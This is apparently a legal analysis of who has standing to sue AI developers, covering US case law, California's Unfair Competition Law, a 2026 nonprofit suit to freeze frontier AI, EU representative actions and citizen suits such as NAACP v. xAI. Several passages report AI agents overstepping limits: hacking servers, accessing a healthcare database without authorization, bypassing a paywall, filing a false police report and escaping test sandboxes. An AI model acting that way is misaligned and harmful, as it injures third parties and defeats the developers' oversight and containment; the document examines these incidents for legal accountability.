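Judges rarely put numbers on a risk, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national regulations, did so in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed farmers to keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet radiation. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, said this increased its members' risk of illness. Its expert expected more than 10 deaths and more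 than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer across the population.

At first the court dismissed the case because the yearly risk to each member seemed trivial. It withdrew that decision after the EPA's own expert explained that a lifetime risk was the more appropriate measure. The industry put the lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 200,000, and the EPA put it at 1 in 129,000. (Spread over 75 years, 1 in 200,000 is about 1 in 15 million a year, so the choice of measure made a big difference.) NRDC had nearly half a million members, which gives:

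- 500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5 expected cancers
- 500,000 ÷ 129,000 ≈ 3.9 expected cancers

The court inferred that two to four NRDC members would develop cancer because of the rule, and it found that NRDC had standing. NRDC then lost on the merits.

The same arithmetic can, in principle, be applied to an AI model. Suppose that releasing a model adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of an attack that kills 1% of Americans, and that a group's 500,000 members are as exposed as everyone else. Each member's added risk of death is 1/2,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 200,000. These numbers are invented for illustration.

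| | Methyl bromide rule (industry's estimate) | Invented AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Nonfatal skin cancer | Death |
| Added risk to each member | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected number of members harmed | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that at least one member is harmed | About 92% | 0.05% |
| Members harmed if the harm occurs | Usually 1 to 5 | About 5,000 |

A judge who looked only at expected harm would find the AI case stronger, because the harm is death rather than cancer. But the D.C. Circuit could say that some members would get cancer, while nobody could say that the AI release would harm any member. In 1,999 cases out of 2,000 it would harm none of them. In the remaining case it would kill about 5,000, and by then an injunction would be useless.

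This difference may matter less in law than it seems to. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to give a group standing based on the statistical likelihood that some unidentified member would suffer harm. A group now has a better chance if it names a member and argues that this person's own risk is large enough. In both examples, a named member's risk is 1 in 200,000, which may no longer be enough to give anyone standing. The D.C. Circuit itself noted that appeals courts disagreed about small risks, and it declined to say whether judges should use numbers at all.

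The same court soon became stricter. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, argued that a weak federal standard for tire-pressure monitors would cause crashes that a better one would prevent. The D.C. Circuit (2007) asked for more evidence on standing and required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase. The D.C. Circuit (2008) then dismissed the challenge. Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the 2007 opinion, later wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion*.

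A plaintiff challenging an AI release would also have much weaker evidence than NRDC had. Both sides in the pesticide case used a model built by the EPA's expert, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.6. No comparable model exists for the chance that an AI release leads to a catastrophe, and reasonable experts could differ by a factor of 100. If the release in the example added a 1 in 200,000 chance of the attack instead of 1 in 2,000, each member's risk would fall to 1 in 20 million.

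A developer's own risk assessment would probably be the best evidence available, since the company could hardly call it speculation. General warnings about AI risk, like those from OpenAI's leaders that Hunt's complaint cited, are less useful because they do not show how much danger a particular release adds, or to whom.

Human choices cause a further difficulty. In NRDC's case the chain ran from pesticide to emissions to thinner ozone to cancer, and every step after farmers used the pesticide was a chemical or biological process. In the hypothetical attack, somebody has to decide to hurt people, get past the model's safeguards, obtain materials and succeed before the police intervene. That chain looks much like the one in *Clapper*, which also depended on people's decisions.

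An escape from a test environment involves fewer outsiders, because the developer runs the agents, chooses their safeguards and builds the sandbox. A defendant might still argue that an AI agent acts independently, and no court seems to have ruled on whether an agent's actions count as the choices of an independent actor. But that argument would be awkward for a company whose duty was to contain the agent. A plaintiff with vulnerable systems therefore probably has a better chance of challenging containment than of challenging a release that criminals might misuse.

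### Harms that everyone shares

A plaintiff can have standing even if millions of other people face the same harm. Federal courts reject suits based only on a "generalized grievance", a complaint that any member of the public could make, such as that somebody is breaking the law. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court explained that the harm in such cases is usually abstract as well as widely shared. If one accident physically injures thousands of people, each has a concrete injury and can sue.

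In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court (2007) applied this idea to climate change, which affects everyone. Massachusetts wanted the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The state showed that the sea had risen 10 to 20 centimeters during the twentieth century and was already covering coastal land, much of which the state owned. The Court found standing by five votes to four, and added that the risk of catastrophe was real, though remote. It also quoted a lower court's view that the more drastic an injury is, the smaller the increase in its probability needed for standing, which is the closest the justices have come to Sand's expected-value test.

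The EPA also argued that regulating American cars would achieve nothing, because growing emissions from China and India would cancel out the benefit. AI developers are likely to argue similarly that if they held back a dangerous model, a competitor would release one. The Court's answer to the EPA was that an order only has to reduce the risk to some extent. That answer works better for carbon dioxide than for AI models, because every ton avoided helps a little. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model the following month, delaying the first one may hardly reduce the risk. The developer's argument is much weaker against a suit over containment, because competitors don't control whether OpenAI's agents escape its sandbox.

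*Massachusetts* would help a private researcher less than it first appears to. The Court gave the state "special solicitude" as a sovereign. Congress had also created a procedural right to challenge the EPA's refusal, and that right relaxed the usual requirements of immediacy and redress. The state was also already losing land. Unlike Hunt, a state attorney general who sued an AI developer in federal court could at least ask for the same solicitude.

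### Missing or false information

SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely heavily on publication, so an outsider might have a complaint about a missing document even when the danger is too speculative to count as an injury. In *Informational Standing*, Sunstein (1999) described disclosure laws as an alternative to direct commands and observed that legal rights to information create new problems for standing law. The main one is deciding who is injured when the information isn't disclosed.

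*Akins* is the most favorable decision for plaintiffs. A group of voters believed that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a lobbying organization, had to disclose its donors and campaign spending as a "political committee". The Federal Election Commission disagreed and dismissed their complaint. The Supreme Court held that the voters had an injury in fact because they could not get information that, on their reading, the statute required AIPAC to make public. The information would have helped them, and others they shared it with, evaluate candidates.

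The Court set a stricter test in *TransUnion*. Some of the claims concerned the format of the agency's letters, which split the required information between two mailings. There was no evidence that anyone in the class except the lead plaintiff, Sergio Ramirez, had opened them. The Court held that an informational injury needs "downstream consequences", such as a lost chance to correct an error before a lender sees it. But it distinguished *Akins* because TransUnion had not withheld any information and the credit law did not entitle the whole public to it. That leaves some doubt about whether plaintiffs under a public disclosure law must also prove consequences.

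After *TransUnion*, the D.C. Circuit (2022) still found a "quintessential informational injury" when plaintiffs could not learn how much a political group had contributed to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. So *Akins* remains good law, at least for elections. It might not extend much further, because the opinion stressed that the information related directly to voting. A judge could decide that access to an AI company's safety framework is not comparable.

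Suppose Congress passed a version of SB 53 that let anyone sue over a violation, and a developer then failed to publish its safety framework. A hospital choosing between AI models would have a good claim if it could show that it compares frameworks before buying. A researcher who publishes such comparisons would have a reasonable one, since the Court in *Akins* recognized the value of passing information on to others. Someone who never reads safety frameworks and only wants the company to obey the law would have a generalized grievance.

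A false framework is harder to deal with than a missing one, because the plaintiff has received a document, as the class in *TransUnion* had, and would need to explain what the truth would have changed. The hospital could say that it would have bought a different model or paid less, which is an ordinary financial loss. The researcher has a different problem, because anyone who can prove that a framework is false may already know the truth, and would then find it difficult to claim that the developer is withholding it.

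If a plaintiff sues over missing information and wins, a judge could order the developer to publish or correct its framework, but an injury from missing information does not justify an order to strengthen a safeguard. Some of the most useful information would also stay secret. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. The public has no right to the summaries of internal risk that developers send to the state, so nobody outside the government is injured by not receiving them.

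Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the hospital and the researcher would have no claim despite their injuries, because only the attorney general can enforce either act. The voters in *Akins*, by contrast, had a cause of action because Congress let "any person" complain to the Federal Election Commission and "any party aggrieved" by a dismissal sue the commission. The Court held that the second provision overrode the presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* against reviewing an agency's refusal to act.

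An AI statute could include a similar clause that lets outsiders sue the regulator instead of the developer. If SB 53 had one, and the attorney general had dismissed the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the group could have asked a judge whether the attorney general had read OpenAI's framework correctly. The attorney general might still have declined to sue for another lawful reason, such as the cost of the case, but OpenAI and its competitors would have learned what the framework required.

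## Suits by organizations

A nonprofit that monitors AI developers is a more likely plaintiff than a lone researcher, because it has staff who read safety frameworks and can raise money for lawyers. But expertise and concern don't give either a group or a person standing. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Sierra Club lacked standing to stop a ski resort in a California valley. The club had relied on its long interest in nature and had not alleged that any of its members used the valley.

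In federal court, an organization can sue on behalf of members who have been or will be injured, or over harm to itself. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) has its own standing rule, which is easier for nonprofits to satisfy in one respect and harder in another. The most ambitious AI safety suit so far depends on that rule.

### Suing on behalf of members

The test for the first form comes from a dispute about apples, *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), which has nothing to do with the Hunt who sued OpenAI in Hawaii. North Carolina had forbidden sellers to print any grade except the federal one on closed crates of apples. Growers in Washington had built their reputation on their own state's stricter grades, and a commission that promoted their apples sued for them. The Supreme Court allowed the suit and set three conditions:

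1. The group's members would have standing to sue on their own. In practice, one such member is enough.
2. The interests that the group wants to protect are relevant to its purpose.
3. Neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part in the case.

The third condition usually rules out damages, because a court would have to calculate each member's loss. An order to contain AI agents better would not require that calculation, and any AI safety group would meet the second condition. The first condition is the obstacle, because the group needs a member whose own risk is serious enough to count as an injury, and since *Summers* it normally has to name that member.

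Under *Hunt*, an association of hospitals or software companies may therefore be a better plaintiff than an AI safety group, because it could probably name a member whose systems an AI agent has already attacked. Most AI watchdogs could not, and many have donors and staff but no members. The Washington commission had no formal members either, but the Court treated the growers as members because they elected the commission and paid for it. Subscribers to a watchdog's mailing list would have a weaker claim to be treated as members.

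Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2024 that associations should perhaps not be able to sue for their members at all. No other justice joined that opinion, and *Hunt* remains the law.

### Suing over harm to the group itself

The second form goes back to *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). A fair-housing nonprofit in Richmond, Virginia, suspected a landlord of steering Black renters away from certain apartments, so it sent one Black and one white tester to ask about vacancies. The landlord's staff told the Black tester that nothing was available but offered apartments to the white tester. The nonprofit alleged that the landlord's practices had drained its resources and impaired its counseling and referral service for people looking for homes. The Supreme Court held that this would be a concrete injury to the group's activities, and more than a setback to its beliefs.

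For four decades many lower courts read *Havens* generously, often granting standing to groups that showed they had moved money or staff from other projects to fight the defendant's conduct. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to make the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The associations said they had paid for their own studies of the drug and spent heavily on petitions and public education, at the expense of other work.

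All nine justices held that they lacked standing. The Court wrote that a group the defendant has not otherwise injured "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against the defendant. It called *Havens* an unusual case and read it narrowly. In *Havens*, the landlord had given the nonprofit's employees false information, which directly interfered with a service the nonprofit already provided. The Court compared this to a manufacturer selling defective goods to a retailer.

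AI watchdogs respond to worrying releases mostly with research and advocacy, and after this decision that work does not give them standing in federal court. A group that provides a service has a better chance. Suppose a nonprofit advises hospitals on which AI models are safe to use, and a developer publishes a false account of its safeguards. Relying on that account, the nonprofit gives bad advice and has to redo its work. This looks much like *Havens*, where the landlord lied about vacancies. It would be less like *Havens* if the developer had told the truth but released a dangerous model.

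### California's different test

Until 2004, anybody could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on behalf of the general public, injured or not. Some lawyers abused this by threatening thousands of small businesses, such as garages and restaurants, with suits over trivial violations and then offering to settle. In November 2004 California's voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. Public prosecutors can still sue without meeting either requirement.

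A small financial loss can be enough to sue. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), California's supreme court let people sue because they had bought locks falsely labeled as made in America. The same court confirmed in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a plaintiff who has lost a little money can also ask for an order that protects the whole public.

But the plaintiff must have suffered the loss itself. *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009) held that a union could not sue under the UCL for losses that only its members had suffered. A group that would pass the *Hunt* test in federal court can therefore fail in a California court. For example, an association of hacked hospitals would need one of the hospitals to join the suit.

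The question in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023) was whether a nonprofit loses "money or property" when it diverts staff time. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of discouraging doctors in its network from referring patients to out-of-network providers, and some doctors said it had threatened to expel them. The association's staff investigated, advised doctors, and raised the matter with Aetna and regulators. The association estimated that this took 200 to 250 hours that staff would otherwise have spent on other work.

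The court held that an organization has standing under the UCL when it furthers a genuine, preexisting mission by spending resources to respond to perceived unfair competition that threatens that mission. Resources spent on UCL litigation or preparing for it don't count. Staff time can count even if the organization would have paid the same salaries anyway, because it loses the value of the other work those employees would have done. The court found the association's evidence of standing sufficient to go to trial but did not finally decide whether it had standing.

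The two courts would treat the same spending quite differently:

| What the group spent resources on | Federal court after *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* | California court under *Aetna* |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing its own servers after an AI agent broke in | Counts | Counts |
| Redoing advice that relied on a developer's false statement | Probably counts | Counts if advice of this kind was already part of its mission |
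| Taking staff off planned work to warn the public about a release | Does not count | Probably counts if the release threatens an existing mission |
| Gathering evidence for the lawsuit | Does not count | Does not count |

The California rule may not survive in its present form. The text of Proposition 64 includes a complaint about suits by lawyers whose clients had not been injured "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution". *Aetna* came out eleven months before the U.S. Supreme Court's mifepristone decision, and the California court drew on federal cases that had followed the generous reading of *Havens*. A defendant can now argue that the same spending is no longer an injury in fact under the Constitution and so does not satisfy the UCL either. The argument is serious, but a trial judge in San Francisco has to follow *Aetna* unless the California Supreme Court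 overrules it.

### *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court to stop them from building more powerful AI. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen (the consumer group that lost the tire-pressure case), Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The lawyers on Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* include Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026, and Tyler Whitmer of LASST, the nonprofit with its own suit against OpenAI.

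The nonprofits begin by citing past incidents involving AI agents. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, they cite an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to Philadelphia's police, and an agent that bypassed a paywall to access Georgia's vote counts. None of the victims is a plaintiff, so the four groups must show an injury of their own.

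The groups suing AI companies base their standing on diverted resources. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the plaintiffs say they had to take resources from other planned work to address the acute harms that each company's models threaten. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) attributes a similar claim to Irreplaceable. Neither report gives hours or sums for any of the four. At the start of a case, a California judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so a general claim of diversion could get past the first challenge. Later, the groups would need records like the medical association's estimate of its hours.

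*Aetna* will probably affect the four differently. Public Citizen has campaigned on consumer safety since 1971 and could easily show that its mission predates the conduct it complains of. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, so it would have to explain how cyberattacks by AI agents threaten that work. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn people about advanced AI, which gives it the closest connection to the dispute but perhaps the weakest claim of loss. If agents escape and its staff spend a month explaining why that matters, a defendant can say that they were doing the job they were hired to do. The suit can continue even if only one of the four has standing.

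The plaintiffs also have to connect their loss to each defendant. The four later incidents they list at the start all involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta and SpaceX could reply that nobody at Public Citizen had to drop other work because of them, unless the plaintiffs have further evidence.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

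- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches humans at most mental tasks) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

According to EconoTimes, the order the plaintiffs want would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the complaint. It would also stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable ones. EconoTimes reports that the order would leave existing versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the market.

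Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no court response from any defendant. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after being served, so the first responses are due in mid-December at the earliest. The companies will probably first ask the judge to dismiss the case, and lack of standing is an obvious ground.

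### Borrowing a duty from another law

Because the UCL treats a breach of almost any other law as "unlawful", a plaintiff can rely on a duty in another law and ask for a court order under the UCL. The nonprofits rely on public nuisance law, among other grounds. According to ABC News, they claim that the companies endanger health and interfere with the use of property, which closely matches how California's Civil Code defines a nuisance.

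A claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) may be a way around the special injury that a private plaintiff normally needs in a nuisance case. An advocacy group that has lost some staff time would struggle to show such an injury, but the UCL requires only lost money or property. The companies will no doubt argue that plaintiffs should not be able to avoid the special injury requirement by adding a second statute. The nonprofits can answer that a UCL claim is separate, with its own standing rule and weaker remedies, which exclude damages.

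A different group might want to base a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53. That statute does not forbid any of the five practices by name, and a large developer may pursue all of them if it publishes a framework, follows it and tells the truth. But departing from the framework would be a violation, which a private plaintiff could try to use. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, though this does not clearly prevent private plaintiffs from seeking a court order under the UCL.

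California's supreme court has usually allowed borrowing of this kind. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), it let a private company sue a supermarket chain under the UCL for selling cigarettes to minors, although the borrowed provision was a criminal law that only prosecutors could enforce. (Under Proposition 64, the company would now also need to show a loss.) In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers based a UCL claim on a federal law on bank fees after Congress had repealed the clause that let people sue under it. The court allowed the claim, reasoning that the borrowed law need not give plaintiffs a right to sue because they are enforcing the UCL. Only a law that actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct can block such a claim.

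California's legislature wrote such a bar into the state's consumer privacy act, which provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 has no equivalent sentence, and it preserves remedies under other laws. SB 53 does let employees sue a developer that punishes them for reporting dangers, so developers can argue that the legislature chose where it wanted private suits and left enforcement of the safety framework to the attorney general. They can also cite *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), which reaffirmed that a violation of the state's insurance practices act cannot by itself support a private UCL claim. But that exception rests on an earlier decision about the insurance act, and *Rose*, decided on the same day as *Zhang*, is closer to SB 53. A private plaintiff would probably win this argument, but no appeals court seems to have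 ruled on it.

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex shows how such a suit might work. Monitoring AI developers was already the group's mission when OpenAI released the model. If its staff had put aside other work to warn users about the missing safeguards, those hours might count as a loss under *Aetna*. Hours spent building a case against OpenAI would not, and the two can be hard to separate in a small watchdog, where the same people tend to do both. If the group had standing, it could have asked a judge to decide whether the framework required the safeguards and, if so, to order OpenAI to apply them.

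Even a successful suit might not have had a lasting effect, because SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks and OpenAI could have rewritten the ambiguous passage in its own favor. The public would at least have had a clearer framework and a reason for the change.

### Whether a judge would halt development

In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems substantial but the injunction much harder to justify, partly because the nonprofits tend to treat incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it. People fly in aircraft and take medicines that nobody can predict with certainty, because somebody has assessed and limited the risks. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, published before the filing, also urged caution about suing to prevent an AI disaster.

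A California judge can decline to decide a UCL claim that would require the court to make complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a hospital district lost money when the middleman between it and an insurer went bankrupt, and it argued that the insurer's payment system was unfair. The appeals court refused to rule on the claim because that would have meant deciding how the state should finance health care. A request to freeze the most advanced models of five companies would raise a much larger question of the same type. The judge would face it without a jury, since UCL claims carry no right to one.

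The Supreme Court showed similar caution in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). Several states, New York City and three land trusts sued five power producers over climate change, calling their emissions a public nuisance and asking a federal judge to cap them. The Court threw out the federal nuisance claim without dissent. It noted that judges lack the scientific and economic resources of the Environmental Protection Agency, which Congress had already put in charge of regulating such emissions.

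No agency has comparable authority over frontier AI in the United States, so the nonprofits can say that the judge has nobody to defer to. But elected officials have considered the subject and chosen milder measures, which makes the nonprofits' case harder. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, took its place a year later. The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September that calls for outside safety checks but has no mandatory timeline or sanction. A judge who granted the nonprofits' order would impose something stricter than the bill Newsom vetoed.

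An injunction must also specify what the defendant may not do. "More capable" is hard to define for a general-purpose model, since a new version can be better at chemistry and worse at hacking. The freeze would also apply to a model that was slightly more capable but much safer. An order against deploying agents that break into other people's computers would be much easier to write and enforce. If the judge thinks the nonprofits have a case, a narrower order like this seems more likely than a freeze.

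In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal. The motion was still pending in mid-November. The eight states that sued in October want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. The pause could help the states because it suggests that a halt is feasible, but it also lets OpenAI argue that a court order is unnecessary.

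### Representative actions in the European Union

European law avoids much of this trouble by choosing the plaintiffs in advance. Under Directive 2020/1828, each member state approves certain bodies, mostly consumer organizations, to bring "representative actions" against companies that break listed EU laws. To get a court to stop a violation, an approved body does not have to prove that it or any individual consumer suffered a loss, or that the company was careless. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the directive's list.

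The system also limits who can sue and over what. To bring actions in other member states, a body must be a nonprofit with at least 12 months of public work for consumers, and it must be independent of the businesses it might sue. An organization like Public Citizen would probably qualify, but a group concerned only with human extinction might not. The violation must also harm, or be capable of harming, the collective interests of consumers. A chatbot that deceives its users clearly meets this requirement, but a badly built test environment that endangers other companies' servers is a harder case.

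It is also unclear whether consumer groups can sue to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, the models that matter most here. The act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce those duties. That might exclude only national regulators, or it might also stop national courts from ruling on the duties at a consumer group's request. Article 110 points toward the first reading, because it adds the whole act to the directive's list without excepting general-purpose models.

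Experience with other EU technology laws also supports giving consumer groups standing. In May 2025 a consumer organization in North Rhine-Westphalia asked a court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts. One of its arguments relied on the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission alone enforces. The court rejected that argument and the rest of the request on the merits, within weeks and without requiring the organization to prove an injury. In October 2025 the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom won an order from an Amsterdam court requiring Meta to offer Dutch users a feed that does not rely on profiling and to preserve their choice of it. Meta objected that the Commission and EU regulators should handle such matters, and said it would appeal.

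These cases are not conclusive for AI models. The Digital Markets Act has a procedure for cooperation between national courts and the Commission, but the AI Act has none for general-purpose models. A developer could argue that the omission was deliberate.

Member states had until December 25, 2022 to write the directive into national law, and in January 2023 the Commission began proceedings against 24 of the 27 for failing to do so completely. Ireland's first action came in May 2025, when the Irish Council for Civil Liberties went to the High Court over Microsoft's online advertising system. There is no official EU-wide count, because member states do not have to start reporting the number of completed actions to the Commission until June 2027. No representative action over a developer's duties for general-purpose models appears to have reached judgment.

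Groups that cannot sue can still use Article 85 of the AI Act, which lets any person or organization report a suspected violation to a national market surveillance authority. These authorities mainly deal with AI systems, not the underlying general-purpose models. For models, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a serious risk. An outside group could try to persuade the panel to send an alert, but the group has no right to a decision.

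If the Commission then does nothing, the group will find it very hard to sue. Under the EU's treaties, a private plaintiff challenging a decision addressed to someone else must generally be "individually concerned" by it. In *Carvalho v. Parliament and Council* (2021), families from several countries and a Swedish association of young Sami people argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. The Court of Justice refused to hear the case because climate change affects everyone, so the targets did not single out these plaintiffs. Most challenges over catastrophic AI risk would fail for the same reason. The EU test is stricter than the one in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where a widely shared harm did not rule out standing.

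EU legislators have made an exception for the environment. A 2006 regulation, widened in 2021, allows qualifying environmental groups to require the Commission to review some of its own decisions and to challenge the answer in court. The AI Act has no similar provision.

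## Citizen suits

American law made a larger and much earlier exception for the environment. In 1970 the Clean Air Act let "any person" sue a polluter that broke its rules, and in 1972 the Clean Water Act gave a similar right to anyone whose interests a violation might harm. Harvard law professor Richard Lazarus told Phillis (2026), in *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’*, that Congress knew the government had limited resources and was sometimes the polluter itself. According to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, nearly every major federal environmental statute now has a citizen suit clause.

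A legislature that wanted outsiders to help enforce an AI safety law would probably start by copying one of these clauses. But the federal version is being challenged in a case about the power plant for an AI company's data center.

### From notice to judgment

Citizens can sue a factory under these statutes only for violating a specific legal standard, not merely for polluting. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory that discharges waste into a river must have a permit, which usually limits the amount of each pollutant. The factory has to measure its discharges and file reports that anyone can read. A plaintiff compares the reported discharges with the permit's limits, and judges generally accept the company's own report as proof. Vladeck, a law professor who writes a newsletter about the Supreme Court, describes a Clean Air Act suit over ExxonMobil's complex in Baytown, Texas, where the company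 had itself reported more than 16,000 days of violations over eight years.

For most violations, the plaintiff must notify the violator, the state and the EPA 60 days before suing. This gives the violator time to comply and the government time to bring its own case. *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, describes a notice the group sent in 2025 about plastic pollution near Seadrift, Texas. The state opened an investigation and sued the company before Earthjustice could.

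The plaintiff loses the right to sue if the government "has commenced and is diligently prosecuting" a case. In 1992, for example, Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, told the waste company Laidlaw that it planned to sue over discharges from an incinerator in South Carolina. Laidlaw's lawyer asked the state to sue first, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal judge later held that this was not diligent prosecution, and the group's suit went ahead.

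If the plaintiff wins, the judge can order the company to comply and can impose penalties, which go to the US Treasury. The Clean Air Act lets a judge direct up to $100,000 of the penalties to projects that benefit health or the environment. The plaintiff gets no damages, but the judge can make the company pay for the plaintiff's lawyers and experts, which is called fee shifting. A company that wins can normally recover its legal fees only if the suit was frivolous.

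### Past violations and a neighbor's injury

A polluter that has already stopped may be safe from a citizen suit. In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), a Virginia meatpacker had repeatedly exceeded its permit limits, including those for chlorine and nitrogen. Its last reported violation was in May 1984, and two environmental groups sued in June. Because the Clean Water Act allows suits against a company alleged "to be in violation", in the present tense, the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had to allege in good faith that the violations were continuing or likely to recur. The lower courts eventually cut the penalty from about $1.29 million to about $290,000, because the chlorine problem had ended before the groups sued, while the nitrogen problem might still have been continuing.

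In 1990 Congress changed the Clean Air Act to allow suits over past violations if there is evidence that the company repeated them. But a federal plaintiff also needs standing, which Congress cannot waive. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a Chicago manufacturer had failed for years to file reports about hazardous chemicals. It filed them all after an environmental group gave notice that it planned to sue, and the group sued anyway. The Supreme Court held that the group lacked standing, because a penalty paid to the Treasury would do nothing for the group once the violation had ended.

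An AI developer that had not published its safety framework could avoid a federal citizen suit by posting the document within 60 days of receiving notice of intent to sue. The public would have the framework, but the developer would pay nothing for the delay.

The Supreme Court was more willing to find standing when the violations were still going on. *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) was the same dispute over the South Carolina incinerator, which had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The trial judge found no proof that the mercury had harmed the environment, but the Supreme Court held that standing depends on harm to the plaintiff. Kenneth Lee Curtis, a member of Friends of the Earth who lived half a mile from the plant, wanted to fish and swim in the river as he had as a teenager. He stayed away because he worried about the pollution, and the Court found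 that reasonable.

The Court reasoned that a $405,800 penalty would help Curtis through deterrence, even though the money would go to the Treasury. A company that has to pay is less likely to violate its permit again, so the penalty makes the river safer for the people who use it. This reasoning applies only if the violation was continuing when the plaintiff sued, or could continue without a penalty.

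If a developer's agents have attacked a business's servers, and the developer is still running similar agents without the safeguards the law requires, the same reasoning could give the business standing. A penalty would give the developer a reason to contain the agents. But few people could describe their exposure to an AI model as exactly as Curtis, who knew which plant was discharging which pollutant into which river.

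### *NAACP v. xAI*

The most important citizen suit against an AI company so far is about air pollution and will not decide whether any model is safe. The civil rights organization NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued Elon Musk's company xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech over a gas-fired power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. The plant powers Colossus 2, a data center across the state line in Memphis. The plaintiffs sent their notice on February 13, 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), and sued 60 days later, on April 14.

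The complaint alleges that the companies installed at least 27 gas turbines between August and December 2025 without the required permits. It also alleges that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-causing nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The plaintiffs want the turbines shut down until xAI has permits and pollution controls, and they seek penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting 200 days could therefore cost up to $24.9 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and has no daily penalty.

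xAI's defense is that it did not need permits. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company that the turbines were exempt because they stood on trailers, which made them "mobile", and because each would stay for less than a year. By June 2026 there were 57 of them, according to a Mississippi Today report cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). In May the NAACP asked for a temporary order to stop the turbines while the case continued. It was still waiting for a decision in late October.

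### The Justice Department's attempt to end the suit

On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then have all of it dismissed, including the NAACP's claims. It had not brought an enforcement case against xAI and did not say it would. *Quick Takes*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, called this the first time the United States had intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that a court must dismiss it.

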